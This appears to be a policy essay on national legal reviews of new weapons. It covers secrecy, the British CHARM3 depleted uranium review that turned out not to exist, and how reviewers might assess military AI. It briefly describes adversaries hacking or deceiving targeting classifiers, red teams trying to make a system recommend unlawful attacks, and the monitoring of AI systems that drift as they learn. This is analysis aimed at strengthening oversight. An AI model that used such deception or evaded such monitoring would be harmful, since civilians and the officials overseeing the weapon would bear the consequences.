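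Collingridge's remedy was to stay flexible by adopting a technology in a way that can be reversed and learning from experience. For weapons, this would mean approving them provisionally and reviewing them again once there was evidence from the field. The Dutch commission can impose such a condition, but according to Rappert and colleagues, most states do not keep weapons under review after they enter service.

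### Blinding lasers

States banned lasers designed to blind soldiers in 1995, through a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the same forum that later failed to agree on cluster munitions. Outside organisations played a smaller part in this ban than in the campaign against cluster munitions. Rappert and colleagues attribute the ban mainly to expert discussion in established legal forums.

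Governments could act earlier, without years of casualty figures, because the lasers were designed to blind people. A weapons review ought to work well in such a case, since the reviewer knows the most important fact from the start.

The legal question would still have been difficult under the general rules. International humanitarian law permits soldiers to kill enemy combatants, so a lawyer would have had to decide whether permanently blinding them does more harm than the military purpose requires, even though killing them does not. Reasonable reviewers could have disagreed, and one country's refusal would not have stopped a neighbour from building the weapon. The talks do not show how national reviewers had previously judged such lasers, so the case is weaker evidence against reviews than cluster munitions are. It does show that governments preferred a specific ban to leaving the question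 to each state's lawyers.

### Whether reviews deter unlawful weapons early

If reviews worked well, we would also expect few rejections. The UK Ministry of Defence notes that early legal advice can keep it from wasting "significant resources", and Daoust and colleagues argue that early reviews should discourage manufacturers from developing weapons that armed forces cannot or will not use. On this view, the main effect of reviews is to keep such weapons from being proposed.

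The Dutch ministry's account of warning services early is the best evidence for this view, because it describes what officials do and implies that they have had negative findings. However, the ministry is describing its own work and gives no figures or examples.

W. Hays Parks, who reviewed the American combat shotgun, tried to influence manufacturers directly. In a talk to a defence industry conference in Dallas, published as Parks (2010), *International Legal Initiatives to Restrict Military Small Arms Ammunition*, Parks cautioned against adjusting the standard 5.56-millimetre rifle round to make it "more lethal". Parks argued that doing so would help people who wanted stricter rules, and that if the round performed badly, it would be better to admit that the calibre was too small. Parks also warned the companies that it was risky to use the word "tumbling" to describe what a bullet does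 inside the body.

Only the first warning concerns the weapon itself. A company that followed the second would sell the same bullet with a more careful description. Early legal advice can therefore make a proposal look more lawful without changing what the weapon does to people, so a reviewer's log of warnings should record whether each one led to a change in the weapon or only in its description.

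Defenders of reviews can also argue that a reviewer's job is to apply the law as it stands, and that the law allows a great deal. Parks acknowledged that a ban on "unnecessary suffering" looks odd when soldiers may lawfully, for example, blow enemy combatants apart with artillery or burn them with flamethrowers. But Parks insisted that the legal standard works. Under it, reviewers weigh a bullet's range, accuracy and reliability as well as the wound it causes. Few ordinary weapons will fail that standard, however careful the reviewer is.

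Sweden criticised the American M16 rifle during the Vietnam War, and later proposed new rules on small-calibre ammunition at the conference that produced the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, held from 1978 to 1980. The working group consisted of two members from Sweden and three from the United States, and the conference as a whole saw no need for new rules. Parks, the American negotiator on the issue, attributed the proposal to politics and to a wish to slow a NATO decision on a new calibre while Sweden developed its own rifle. He had an obvious interest in that explanation, but whatever Sweden's motives were, the episode shows how hard it is for one state to turn its own objection to a weapon into a rule for others.

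States seldom promote a new international standard on a weapon after their own reviewers have found it problematic. Rappert and colleagues found "few if any examples" of this. Sweden's rifle proposal may be close to an exception, but Parks's account does not link it to a finding by the Swedish delegation.

Reviewers also may not always apply the existing law strictly. Rappert and colleagues, drawing on work by Hitoshi Nasu and Thomas Faunce on nanotechnology, describe the pressure on a military lawyer once a government has spent years and large sums on a weapon. The officials who want it describe its advantages with confidence, while its long-term effects on health or the environment are uncertain. If the lawyer demands firm proof of harm but accepts a forecast of the benefits, the weapon will nearly always pass, without anyone having to suppress a rejection.

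Rappert and colleagues also found few if any cases of states reviewing a weapon again after evidence that it was doing unacceptable harm in use. Early deterrence cannot explain this gap, because by then the weapon exists and the reviewer has evidence of its effects instead of having to predict them. The Dutch commission extensively revised one opinion in 2015, so a second look is possible, but the ministry did not say which weapon the opinion concerned or whether the new version was stricter.

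## What reviewers disclose to the public and to other states

A government can disclose four things about its weapons reviews: that it has a procedure, that it has reviewed a particular weapon, what the reviewers concluded, and why. Most of what governments have made public concerns the procedure, so an outsider can often learn how a review is supposed to work but seldom whether a given weapon was reviewed.

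Outsiders need to see a review's reasoning to find a mistake in it. But if a state disclosed only that lawyers had reviewed a weapon and on what date, outsiders could check whether it follows its own procedure, and the disclosure would usually give away very little.

### Rules on access in six countries

The table shows how six countries treat their review files. Except for Britain's, the entries come from what governments told Boulanin and Verbruggen in 2017, and the rules may have changed since.

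| Country | Status of the files | Who may read them | The most an outsider can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Unclassified but restricted | Those who need to know | The procedure |
| Netherlands | Restricted | Government employees who need to know | The procedure |
| New Zealand | Kept as public records | Officials; the public may apply under a 1982 act | Possibly the reasoning, on request |
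| Sweden | Open unless classified | Anyone who asks, for unclassified documents | Decisions, and perhaps the reasoning |
| United Kingdom | Confidential legal advice | Government | Whether a review exists, on request; in one case, the result and a summary of the reasons |
| United States | Classified | The office that wrote the review, and lawyers it shares the review with | The full reasoning, in a few published memoranda |

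Belgium limits who can read its reviews even though it does not classify them, so military secrecy cannot be the only reason for restricting access. The Dutch ministry restricts access because its commission's opinions contain operational details and manufacturers' proprietary information. Germany decides on access case by case. Norway's defence plan for 2017 to 2025 called for databases of reviews, but the Norwegian account does not say that the public would be able to use them.

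Sweden has the most open rules of the six. Anyone can request the delegation's record of decisions, which makes it harder for ministers to quietly ignore an advisory finding. However, the projects outsiders would most like to know about are also the most likely to be classified. Neither the Swedish nor the New Zealand account mentions anyone obtaining a review by request, so it is unclear how much a requester would receive.

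The United States is sometimes more open in practice than under its formal rule, as W. Hays Parks's memoranda on the combat shotgun and sniper ammunition show. But both memoranda concerned small arms, a technology about which little is still secret.

In Britain, disclosure depends on whether a requester asks if a review exists or what it contains. In February 2020 Peter Burt used the Freedom of Information Act to ask whether anyone had reviewed the Trident nuclear warhead or its Mark 4A modification under Article 36. The Ministry of Defence (2020) replied 15 days later that it had conducted no such reviews of British nuclear warheads, citing its reservation on nuclear weapons.

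However, when someone requested the legal advice behind a government statement that Britain's nuclear deterrent, and a higher ceiling on its stockpile, complied with international law, the ministry confirmed that it held relevant information but refused to release it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the act, upheld the refusal. The ICO's *Ministry of Defence* (2022) found that legal professional privilege, which protects confidential advice from lawyers to clients, covered everything the ministry had withheld. That advice was not a weapons review, but British weapons reviews also take the form of legal advice, so the ministry could probably withhold them on the same ground.

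### The CHARM3 review that did not exist

CHARM3 is an armour-piercing round fired by the British army's Challenger 2 tank. It contains depleted uranium, a waste product of the nuclear industry that is 70% denser than lead and sharpens itself as it hits armour. The metal is weakly radioactive, and toxic in high doses. When a round strikes a hard surface, it releases dust that can be a health hazard. British forces fired less than 2.9 tonnes of depleted uranium in the wars of 1991 and 2003, according to the Ministry of Defence's undated policy paper, *UK depleted uranium (DU) munitions policy and development*.

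Campaigners had long argued that the ammunition endangered civilians after the fighting ended. The ministry repeatedly assured them that these weapons had passed a legal review. On 10 October 2011 Nick Harvey, the armed forces minister, wrote to the Labour MP Katy Clark that "the conclusions of the original legal weapons review on Charm3 are extant". Clark asked to see the review.

On 26 October Harvey wrote again, saying that "a subsequent search of departmental records has failed to find any such review". Harvey apologised, said the earlier statement had been made "in good faith on the advice of officials", and ordered a review. The Guardian made the exchange public in *Armed forces minister sorry for misleading MPs over depleted uranium* (2011).

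Clark accused the ministry of misleading the public and demanded a public apology. The Campaign Against Depleted Uranium, a British pressure group, wanted the army to withdraw CHARM3 until lawyers had reviewed it. The ministry refused and said its position would not change during the review.

The timing was awkward for the government, which had to decide whether to renew the round's propellant charges, due to expire in 2013. On 27 October the Conservative MP Peter Bottomley proposed a Commons motion, *Depleted Uranium Weapons Renewal* (UK Parliament, 2011), which drew attention to the possible risks to health and the environment and the difficulty of managing contaminated sites.

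### Whether Britain had to review CHARM3

The ministry argued that it had never been obliged to review CHARM3, because it had acquired the round before Britain ratified the Protocol on 28 January 1998. Campaigners replied that CHARM3 entered service in 1999, as a modification of an earlier shell. Manfred Mohr of the International Coalition to Ban Uranium Weapons added that states should review munitions when they modify them.

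Both sides could be right about the dates, since an army can buy ammunition in one year and bring it into service in another. If the campaigners' date is correct, they have the better legal argument, because Article 36 covers the "adoption" of a weapon as well as its acquisition, and Britain's procedure now includes a review at entry into service. The ministry could answer that a treaty does not normally apply to a purchase made before it came into force. Harvey avoided the question by ordering the review "as a special case".

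The ministry's legal argument also makes its earlier assurances harder to understand, because officials who believed CHARM3 was exempt had no reason to cite a review of it. Either the officials who gave those assurances did not know about the exemption, or the ministry thought of it only after the search had failed.

### The campaign to publish the new review

The Campaign Against Depleted Uranium reported that a coalition called the UK Uranium Weapons Network had formally asked the ministry to make the new review public. In February 2012 several organisations and parliamentarians, including the campaign group Article 36, wrote to Harvey asking for openness. Article 36's managing partner explained the request in *Call for increased transparency in UK weapons reviews* (Moyes, 2012). He argued that governments have a moral duty to understand the risks of their weapons, beyond the legal duty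 to review them, and that society should have some oversight of which ways of killing people it accepts.

The group had also filed a freedom of information request to learn which weapons the ministry had reviewed since 1999. This was a smaller demand than publishing the CHARM3 review, but arguably a more useful one, because a list would have shown whether the missing review was an isolated mistake.

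The ministry finished later than it expected. In May 2012 Harvey told Clark that the review should "now be completed by 1 June", according to a written answer reproduced by Battle Updates (2012). Harvey announced the result on 12 July, about eight and a half months after telling the Commons that officials would carry out the review.

### What the ministry published in July 2012

The review concluded that British forces could lawfully use CHARM3 in an international armed conflict, meaning a war between states. In a statement in Hansard's *Written Ministerial Statements* (2012), Harvey withheld the review itself as legal advice given in confidence but summarised its reasoning on five questions.

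| Question | Published answer |
|---|---|
| Does a treaty prohibit it? | No treaty bans depleted uranium in weapons. |
| Does it cause superfluous injury? | No, given the "reassuring conclusions" of scientific studies and the military need for the round. |
| Can forces aim it at military targets only? | Yes, because of crew training, the weapon's design and automated targeting. |
| Will it cause widespread, long-term and severe environmental damage? | Radiation from residues is well below natural levels, and studies have shown no proven link to a significant risk. |
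| Is the law likely to change? | States have not reached a consensus for a ban. |

The answers about treaties and aiming are convincing, because no international agreement banned the material and a tank crew fires at a target it has chosen.

The claim of military need is harder to assess. Harvey said that no alternative round had been shown to have a comparable effect. But the Campaign Against Depleted Uranium's *Managing Acceptability* (2012) cites a report from Jane's, the defence reference publisher, that a round without depleted uranium had performed better in 2005 trials.

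The two claims may be compatible. CHARM3 fits only a rifled gun barrel, while most other modern tanks have smooth barrels and use different ammunition. Harvey may have been comparing CHARM3 only with rounds that the Challenger 2 could fire without a new gun. The ministry started a project to replace the gun but shelved it. Suggested reasons include cost and the discovery that the tungsten alloy in the German-made replacement rounds was itself carcinogenic. This affects the legal test because it is harder to call an injury necessary if the army could have avoided it by buying a different gun. The published summary mentions none of this.

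Harvey's answer on superfluous injury also leaves out the most obvious evidence, which is what CHARM3 does to the crew of a tank it hits. It cites studies of long-term effects on health and the environment instead. The reviewers may have considered wounds as well, but readers cannot tell from the statement.

On the environment, the two sides disagree mainly about civilians. The ministry's policy paper reports that tests found no depleted uranium in more than 99.5% of nearly 1,000 British veterans. That is good evidence about soldiers but much weaker evidence about people who live near a wrecked tank for years. The Campaign Against Depleted Uranium points out that a European Commission committee, whose reassuring opinion the ministry often quoted, had relied on a Kosovo study that included only 25 local civilians. Most of the other subjects were German peacekeepers. Randall Parrish, the science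 coordinator for part of the ministry's own research programme, called the lack of studies on health effects "a major gap".

Part of the evidence was missing because a government had withheld it. Britain told the UN Environment Programme where its forces had fired depleted uranium in Iraq in 2003, but the United States, which had fired at least 60 times as much, did not. The missing locations, poor security and a shortage of money kept the agency from completing a full assessment. The review may still have reached the right conclusion, since the radiation doses scientists measured were low, but "no proven link" is less reassuring when few researchers have been able to look for one.

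Harvey's statement also left the limits of the approval unclear. It described the use of CHARM3 as confined to tank battles and likely only in exceptional circumstances, which reads more like a prediction than a condition. The statement does not specify whether the lawyers attached any conditions, or whether British forces could lawfully use the round in a civil war. Declassified UK's *What is the UK sending to Ukraine?* reports that Britain has since supplied depleted uranium ammunition to Ukraine, but a finding about British forces does not determine whether another army may use it.

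The Campaign Against Depleted Uranium dismissed the statement as "selective transparency". The ministry did choose what to release, and its later policy paper gives only the conclusion, in one sentence. But unlike the earlier assurances, the summary gave critics specific claims to dispute, including the one about alternative rounds.

### Assurances nobody can check

The CHARM3 case shows that a government can assure the public for years that it has reviewed a weapon when it has not. Campaigners distrusted the ministry but could not show that it was wrong while it released no date, author or document for the review. The claim collapsed 16 days after Harvey's letter because an MP asked to see the review and officials had to look for it.

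Poor record-keeping is a more likely explanation than a deliberate lie, since a single request exposed the claim as false. The Campaign Against Depleted Uranium more harshly blames a negligent attitude in a ministry with an interest in keeping the weapon. The motive makes little difference to people outside the ministry, because they can't tell an honest mistake from a true statement by the statement alone.

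One case cannot show how often such assurances are false. Harvey's December 2011 answer about weapons entering service since 1999, quoted by Article 36, may well be true. But it was the same kind of statement from the same ministry as the one Harvey had withdrawn less than two months earlier.

A public list of completed reviews, with dates, would largely solve the problem. If a weapon's existence were secret, a committee of parliamentarians with security clearance could check its entry instead. Without a similar record, a minister's assurance that officials had tested an AI model would be just as hard to check.

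### Reasons for secrecy

Governments give three main reasons for keeping reviews secret. The most obvious is that a review describes what a weapon can and cannot do. The UK Ministry of Defence wrote in 2016 that reviews inherently involve classified material, so openness would always be "bounded by important concerns of national security". An enemy who learned how accurate a missile was, or how often it failed, could plan around it. That risk justifies withholding test results, but rarely justifies refusing to say whether a review took place.

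Governments also withhold reviews to protect commercial confidentiality. Manufacturers give reviewers designs and data that competitors would like to see, and might provide less if they expected governments to publish them. Officials could address much of this concern by removing the technical details from a review and publishing the legal argument. The CHARM3 statement partly supports McClelland's doubts about censored reviews, because readers could not tell how thoroughly the lawyers had examined the science. But they could still identify a factual claim that needed more explanation.

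The third reason is that reviews are legal advice. Lawyers may be franker about a weapon's problems if they know their advice will stay private, and a ministry that feared publication might prefer to get that advice orally. But legal privilege protects the whole document, even passages that contain no military or commercial secrets. The privilege belongs to the client, so a government can choose to publish. Harvey's summary disclosed the main reasoning without releasing the advice itself.

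Secrecy also limits who can contribute. Rappert and colleagues argue that states usually leave decisions about weapons to a small circle of government, military and commercial officials, which narrows the knowledge and concerns that inform those decisions. They give the example of sensor-fuzed weapons, which use sensors to find their targets. There was little data on how these weapons affected civilians, so organisations including Landmine Action and Handicap International asked for technical information to estimate the risk. Outsiders need the government's evidence most when a weapon is new, because they cannot yet collect their own from the battlefield.

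### The comparison with medicines

Critics often compare weapons with medicines. Article 36's *'Virtually no public scrutiny'* (2015) summarises an interview in which the group's director, Thomas Nash, said that the public has far less insight into the development of new weapons than of new pharmaceuticals or most consumer goods. After Harvey's apology, the group had already argued that weapons, like health technologies, have intended effects on health and a risk of unintended ones, so governments should compare their standards of evidence and openness for weapons with those for health technologies, and also with those for new police weapons.

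The comparison with drugs works well for harm to bystanders. A civilian near a battlefield has at least as much interest in a weapon's side effects as a patient has in a drug's, and has no chance to refuse exposure. The comparison also weakens the commercial argument for secrecy, since drug companies have trade secrets too.

The comparison with medicines is weaker for performance, because an enemy can study a weapon's test results and adapt to them. Police weapons may therefore be a better model, as they raise similar questions about injury but disclosing their test results would reveal less to a foreign army.

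Nash also suggested that landmines and cluster munitions might never have come into use if states that took humanitarian concerns seriously had reviewed them openly. This is doubtful for cluster munitions, because much of the evidence against them came from years of use. Openness would have helped more after the first wars in which they were used, when campaigners asked governments for data on casualties and failure rates.

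### What states tell one another

Governments share more information about reviews with one another than with the public. In autumn 2015 the British reviewers at Shrivenham hosted a Weapons Review Forum, which the UK Ministry of Defence calls the first international event of its kind. Fourteen states discussed their procedures among themselves and held open sessions with selected academics, procurement teams and defence industry representatives. The organisers also invited the ICRC, the British Red Cross and some campaign groups to contribute.

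Fourteen states attended the forum, which is a large number given that researchers can identify only about twenty that review new weapons, although some may have come to learn how to start. The ministry does not name them. The forum was meant to share good practice, so it dealt mainly with procedure rather than findings on particular weapons. Britain planned a second forum for 2016, when the ICRC was also updating its 2006 guide to legal reviews. The ICRC's 2018 seminar in Australia also dealt with how to carry out reviews.

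Papers and statements for UN weapons talks also mostly outline procedures or, like Russia's in 2019, simply assert compliance. Descriptions of procedure can help a government set up a reviewing body, but they are much less useful for finding out whether a neighbour has reviewed a particular missile.

States are more likely to share information about particular weapons privately with allies. When the United States exports a weapon, it can give the buyer some information from its legal review. British reviewers keep in touch with their counterparts in allied countries, helped by some exchange posts between the British services and foreign forces. These arrangements protect secrets better than a conference would, but they exclude states without close allies, which may also have the fewest experts.

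### Why Britain repeats its allies' reviews

The UK Ministry of Defence says it repeats other countries' reviews because states have different legal obligations and may interpret or implement the same obligation differently.

States have different obligations on cluster munitions, for example. An American lawyer can approve a type that the 2008 convention bans, because the United States has not joined it, but a British lawyer cannot. Obligations also differ on depleted uranium weapons. Belgium banned them domestically in 2007, and Costa Rica did so in 2011, so Britain's finding on CHARM3 would be of no use to a Belgian reviewer. Differences of interpretation are harder to spot, because two governments can cite the same article and mean different things by it.

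These differences can also cause trouble when allies fight together. Under Norway's rules, reviewers are to look, as far as possible, for problems that might arise because a partner's forces have different obligations or interpret the same ones differently. An ally's legal reasoning can therefore be useful to a Norwegian reviewer even for a weapon that Norway will never buy.

Neither of the British reasons requires a state to repeat the technical work. A shell's fragments travel equally far whichever state fires it, so one state can use another's test results in its own review if the weapon and the conditions are similar. New Zealand's reviewers must consider how other states use a weapon and whether those states have found it lawful, but New Zealand's director of legal services still makes the decision. This division seems sensible for a small country, which can rely more safely on other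 states' evidence than on their conclusions.

### When the Dutch accept a foreign assessment

The Dutch commission goes further and can accept another government's legal conclusion, depending on whether that government is willing to substantiate it or on the commission's past experience with that country's reviews. The ICRC's guide does not allow this.

The Dutch approach saves time, and it is reasonable when the other government shows its evidence and has the same treaty obligations. Trusting a country's record alone is riskier. Before October 2011, a foreign reviewer would have had good reason to trust Britain, which had a permanent team of military lawyers and a formal procedure. If that reviewer had asked about CHARM3, the ministry would probably have given the same answer it gave campaigners, and the foreign government would have relied on a review that did not exist. Asking Britain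 for the evidence behind its assessment would probably have revealed the mistake, as Clark's request did.

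## How reviewers handle weapons that use AI

Article 36 makes no exception for software, so a weapon that uses AI needs the same legal review as a rifle or a shell. Reviews of these weapons are the most direct evidence of whether an existing review system can assess AI.

According to Buchan, the two main forms of military AI are decision-support systems, which analyse data and suggest targets or plans to people, and decision-making systems, which act without further human input. Decision-making systems include autonomous weapons, which the US Defense Department defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator.

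### Why AI is hard to review

A reviewer has to predict what a weapon will do in normal use. Test results usually support such a prediction because engineers understand, for example, why a shell flies and breaks up as it does. Developers often cannot explain why a neural network behaves as it does. Buchan warns that a system's excellent record of telling combatants from civilians may be due more to luck than to judgement.

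If a system classifies people correctly in all 3,000 test scenes, dividing three by the number of tests suggests a true error rate below about 0.1%, but only for scenes like those in the test. If the soldiers in those scenes usually stood on rough ground and the civilians on paved streets, the system may have learned to recognise the ground, and would then mistake farmers in a field for soldiers. Testing another thousand similar scenes would not reveal this problem, but an explanation of how the system works could reveal it in advance.

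Callahan (2025), in *The Practical Role of 'Test and Evaluation' in Military AI*, puts more trust in testing. Callahan, who works for the company Scale AI, would ask only for proof that a specific system does its task lawfully in a specific context. This is reasonable where the context is narrow, such as shooting down missiles over open sea. Such proof is much harder to get in Callahan's own example, where civilians and irregular fighters drive identical pickup trucks. Callahan proposes testing the system on thousands of ambiguous scenes.

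Buchan's example of a system outside its tested conditions is an unmanned vehicle armed with a machine gun. In tests it distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does far worse at high speed on unstable ground in bad weather. The reviewer can approve it and give commanders a checklist of conditions for its use. This ordinary conditional approval works because somebody tested the vehicle in bad weather, and a reviewer cannot write a condition for a weakness that nobody looked for.

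Buchan therefore puts the burden on the technical experts to satisfy the reviewer that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, the reviewer may have to limit the weapon to defence or to stable environments, or insist on direct human control throughout. If those limits are impossible or inadequate, the reviewer may have to reject the weapon. Lawyers who now demand firm proof of harm before objecting would have to change their approach considerably.

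Some AI systems keep learning while in use, so tests describe only the version that existed at the time. Even systems that do not learn in use need frequent updates. Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (Lieber Institute, 2025) compares buying some military AI to buying a service rather than goods. A review tied to one purchase decision is poorly suited to AI bought this way.

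Enemies might also hack a system and redirect it at civilians, or change how a school bus looks so that the software classifies it as a military transport. Reviewers may ignore misuse by their own troops, but enemy deception is routine in war, so it is arguably part of a weapon's normal conditions of use.

AI adds legal questions as well as technical ones. Reviewers have usually left commanders to judge whether a particular attack would hit a lawful target or harm too many civilians. With an autonomous weapon, part of that judgement depends on software that runs after the commander has launched the weapon. Reviewers therefore have to ask whether forces can use it and still follow the rules on targeting and civilian harm. Much of the data they need belongs to the manufacturer, and Goussac and Liivoja found that contracts and proprietary rights can make it hard to share.

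### When targeting software needs a review

Israel used three AI systems to find targets in the war with Hamas that began in 2023. Lavender marked suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, "Where's Daddy?" tracked people to their homes, and Gospel proposed buildings and other structures. Human analysts checked suggestions from Lavender and Gospel, and officers made the final decisions.

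Buchan counts all three systems as means of warfare because they inform targeting, even though a person makes the final decision. Israel is not bound by Article 36, but a state that is bound by it would have to review systems like these.

The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so its lawyers have to decide whether software is part of one. The Netherlands and Switzerland say that reviewers of a missile need to consider its targeting sensor if the sensor is a critical component. Buchan treats all of Iron Dome, Israel's air defence system, as a weapon system because an uninterrupted chain of steps runs from detecting a rocket to intercepting it. Putting an analyst in the middle of such a chain could exempt the software from American review, even if the analyst only had time to approve its suggestions.

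The same question now arises for general-purpose models. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that models such as Claude and ChatGPT can help troops identify likely targets, and that Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American operation against Iran. By Buchan's definition, a model used this way is a means of warfare, whatever its developer built it for.

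Early in that war, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school, reportedly because outdated data labelled it a military facility. NOTUS does not say that AI chose the target. But a review of the software alone would have missed this kind of error, because the fault lay in the data people relied on.

Goussac and Liivoja want reviewers to spend less effort on classifying systems. They favour what the Australian lawyer Damian Copeland calls a functional approach, in which the reviewer asks what a system does, whether international law regulates that function, and whether forces can use the system within those rules. This seems better than arguing about whether Lavender is a weapon, because the danger to civilians is the same either way. But reviewers would have to assess many more systems, and an office the size of Britain's would struggle to keep up.

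### When an AI weapon needs another review

Buchan applies to AI the general rule that a modified weapon needs another review only if the change is material. For example, a program that defends a state's own networks would need another review if engineers altered it to pursue attackers into the attackers' networks. Buchan therefore rejects continuous review throughout a weapon's life.

Australia's 2024 guide to legal review, which Buchan quotes, takes the opposite position and says that review of autonomous weapons "will be expanded" to run from inception through acquisition and in-service use. In a 2023 article, Copeland, Liivoja and Lauren Sanders also favoured review throughout a system's life.

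Buchan's rule works well for deliberate modifications, because engineers know when they have installed new software. It works less well for a system that learns. Such a system may go through many small changes, none of them material, until it behaves quite differently, and nobody would know without testing it again. Life-cycle review would catch this drift, but lawyers would have to keep reviewing weapons that had not changed materially.

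The two positions could be combined. Engineers would monitor the weapon constantly, and lawyers would review it again when the monitoring showed a material change. The state would still use Buchan's rule to decide when a new legal review was due, but it would have a way to detect the changes that require one.

### Senior approval in the United States

The United States has gone further than most countries by adding a separate procedure for autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which updated a 2012 directive, requires three senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and three to approve them again before fielding. These approvals are in addition to the legal review.

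| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Legal review | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |
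| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed the weapon under those conditions |
| Later changes | The design must limit failures and their consequences | Monitoring is in place, and tests have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |

The officials are senior but not very independent of the people who want the weapon. The head of research and engineering helps make the first decision, and the head of acquisition helps make the second. Requiring their approval raises technical and policy questions that a lawyer might not ask, and makes named leaders responsible for the decision.

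Many weapons need no senior approval. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. It also exempts some supervised defensive weapons, such as a gun that protects a crewed ship from incoming missiles, and systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities. Purchasing rules are supposed to require officials to record why a weapon is exempt, much as British lawyers record a "non-review".

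Under the directive, a modified version of an approved weapon needs senior approval again if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. Including countermeasures is useful because an enemy can change them without anyone modifying the weapon. However, the directive applies this rule to modified versions and variants, so it is unclear whether a new enemy tactic alone would require another approval.

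When a weapon undergoes smaller changes after its first operational tests, testers check that its safety features still work. The Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, directs how much further testing a new mode of operation gets. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office by about half in 2025.

In cases of "urgent military need", the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive senior approval. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls this a significant loophole. The waiver does not appear to cover the legal review itself, because another part of the directive requires the military departments to conduct one. But senior officials would no longer check that the legal review was complete.

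### How many weapons have had senior approval

In 2019, seven years after the policy began, a Pentagon spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review" (Breaking Defense, 2023). A Congressional Research Service report from the same year, cited by Human Rights Watch, also identified no such weapon. Nobody seems to have published a later count, or any count of waivers.

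Breaking Defense suggests that either no proposed weapon was both autonomous enough and lethal enough to need the review, or those that were had received waivers. Developers may also have kept a person in charge of choosing targets so that their weapons would stay exempt, in which case the policy would have influenced designs without producing any reviews. This last explanation is a guess, but it fits what the Dutch say about services withdrawing requests that they expect reviewers to refuse.

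When DefenseScoop asked for newer information in 2023, Defense Department officials stressed that they meant to act in a trustworthy manner but repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*). DefenseScoop found them just as reticent in 2024.

Section 1066 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* requires the Pentagon to tell Congress which lethal autonomous weapons it has approved, has not approved, has exempted by waiver or is still reviewing, with dates. The first report was due by 31 December 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the requirement continues each year until the end of 2029.

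This list, like a count of formal rejections, could leave out a weapon that its sponsors withdrew before asking for approval. The law also allows a classified annex, so the public may never see the most important information.

The U.S. defence act for fiscal year 2026 also requires the department to notify Congress of every waiver within 30 days, giving the reasons, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration. It also requires the annual report to cover legal reviews. Neither act gives Congress a veto, but a deputy secretary can no longer lawfully grant a waiver without anyone outside the department being told.

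### The rewrite ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum telling the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The 2023 rules may have changed as a result. Annual review makes sense for a technology that changes this fast, but it also gives each new set of officials a regular chance to loosen the rules.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would protect its own troops and allies if the new version of its autonomous weapons policy sped up fielding, compressed testing or reduced human judgement (Gallego, 2026). DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) first reported the letter, and about a week later Gallego told NOTUS that Hegseth's office had not replied. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official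 under President Biden, was less concerned. He trusts the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons because they have to use them.

The directive's 2023 text requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this does not mean manual control of the weapon. A commander can exercise such judgement by deciding where and when to launch a weapon that then finds its own targets. A Pentagon official was therefore wrong to tell NOTUS that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop".

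*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should be expanded to include software that selects targets and commands drones, because the decision to strike is increasingly made in such software. This change would close much of the gap between American rules and Buchan's view of targeting software, at least where no person chooses the targets. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers updating the existing definitions.

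Legal review may also become a more important check on military AI. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that on 9 January Hegseth ordered a policy under which AI vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and in February and March the Pentagon took coercive measures against the company. If vendors can no longer set such limits, the main remaining limits are the law and the Pentagon's own policy, which it can rewrite.

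In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would write the senior review into law, making the review harder for the Pentagon to drop. It would also require records of how weapons select targets and a central collection of failures and near misses. Most of the text follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by two Democrats, Coons and Reed (2026). The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. Liang was unsure whether the Senate's provisions would become law.

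### Joining legal review to testing

Callahan would build the law into the tests. Each system would be tested against benchmarks written for its mission, so software for attacking ships could not qualify through tests in a city. Red teams, specialists who probe a system for weaknesses, would try to make it recommend unlawful attacks. Testing would continue after the system is fielded, using new data from operations.

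The red teams are the most useful part of this because they look for failures that ordinary tests miss. A reviewer could also turn their findings directly into conditions on the weapon's use, such as a ban on attacking vehicles that the system confuses with buses.

Benchmarks are more doubtful where the law calls for a judgement. Callahan suggests checking whether a planning system offers a smaller bomb or another angle of attack when a school stands near the target, and whether it advises against a strike that would do excessive harm. It is fairly easy to score whether the system offers a smaller bomb. But there is no agreed scale for how many civilian deaths are excessive for a given military gain, so whoever wrote the benchmark's answers would in effect be deciding what the law means. Lawyers should write or at least approve those answers, and record their reasons.

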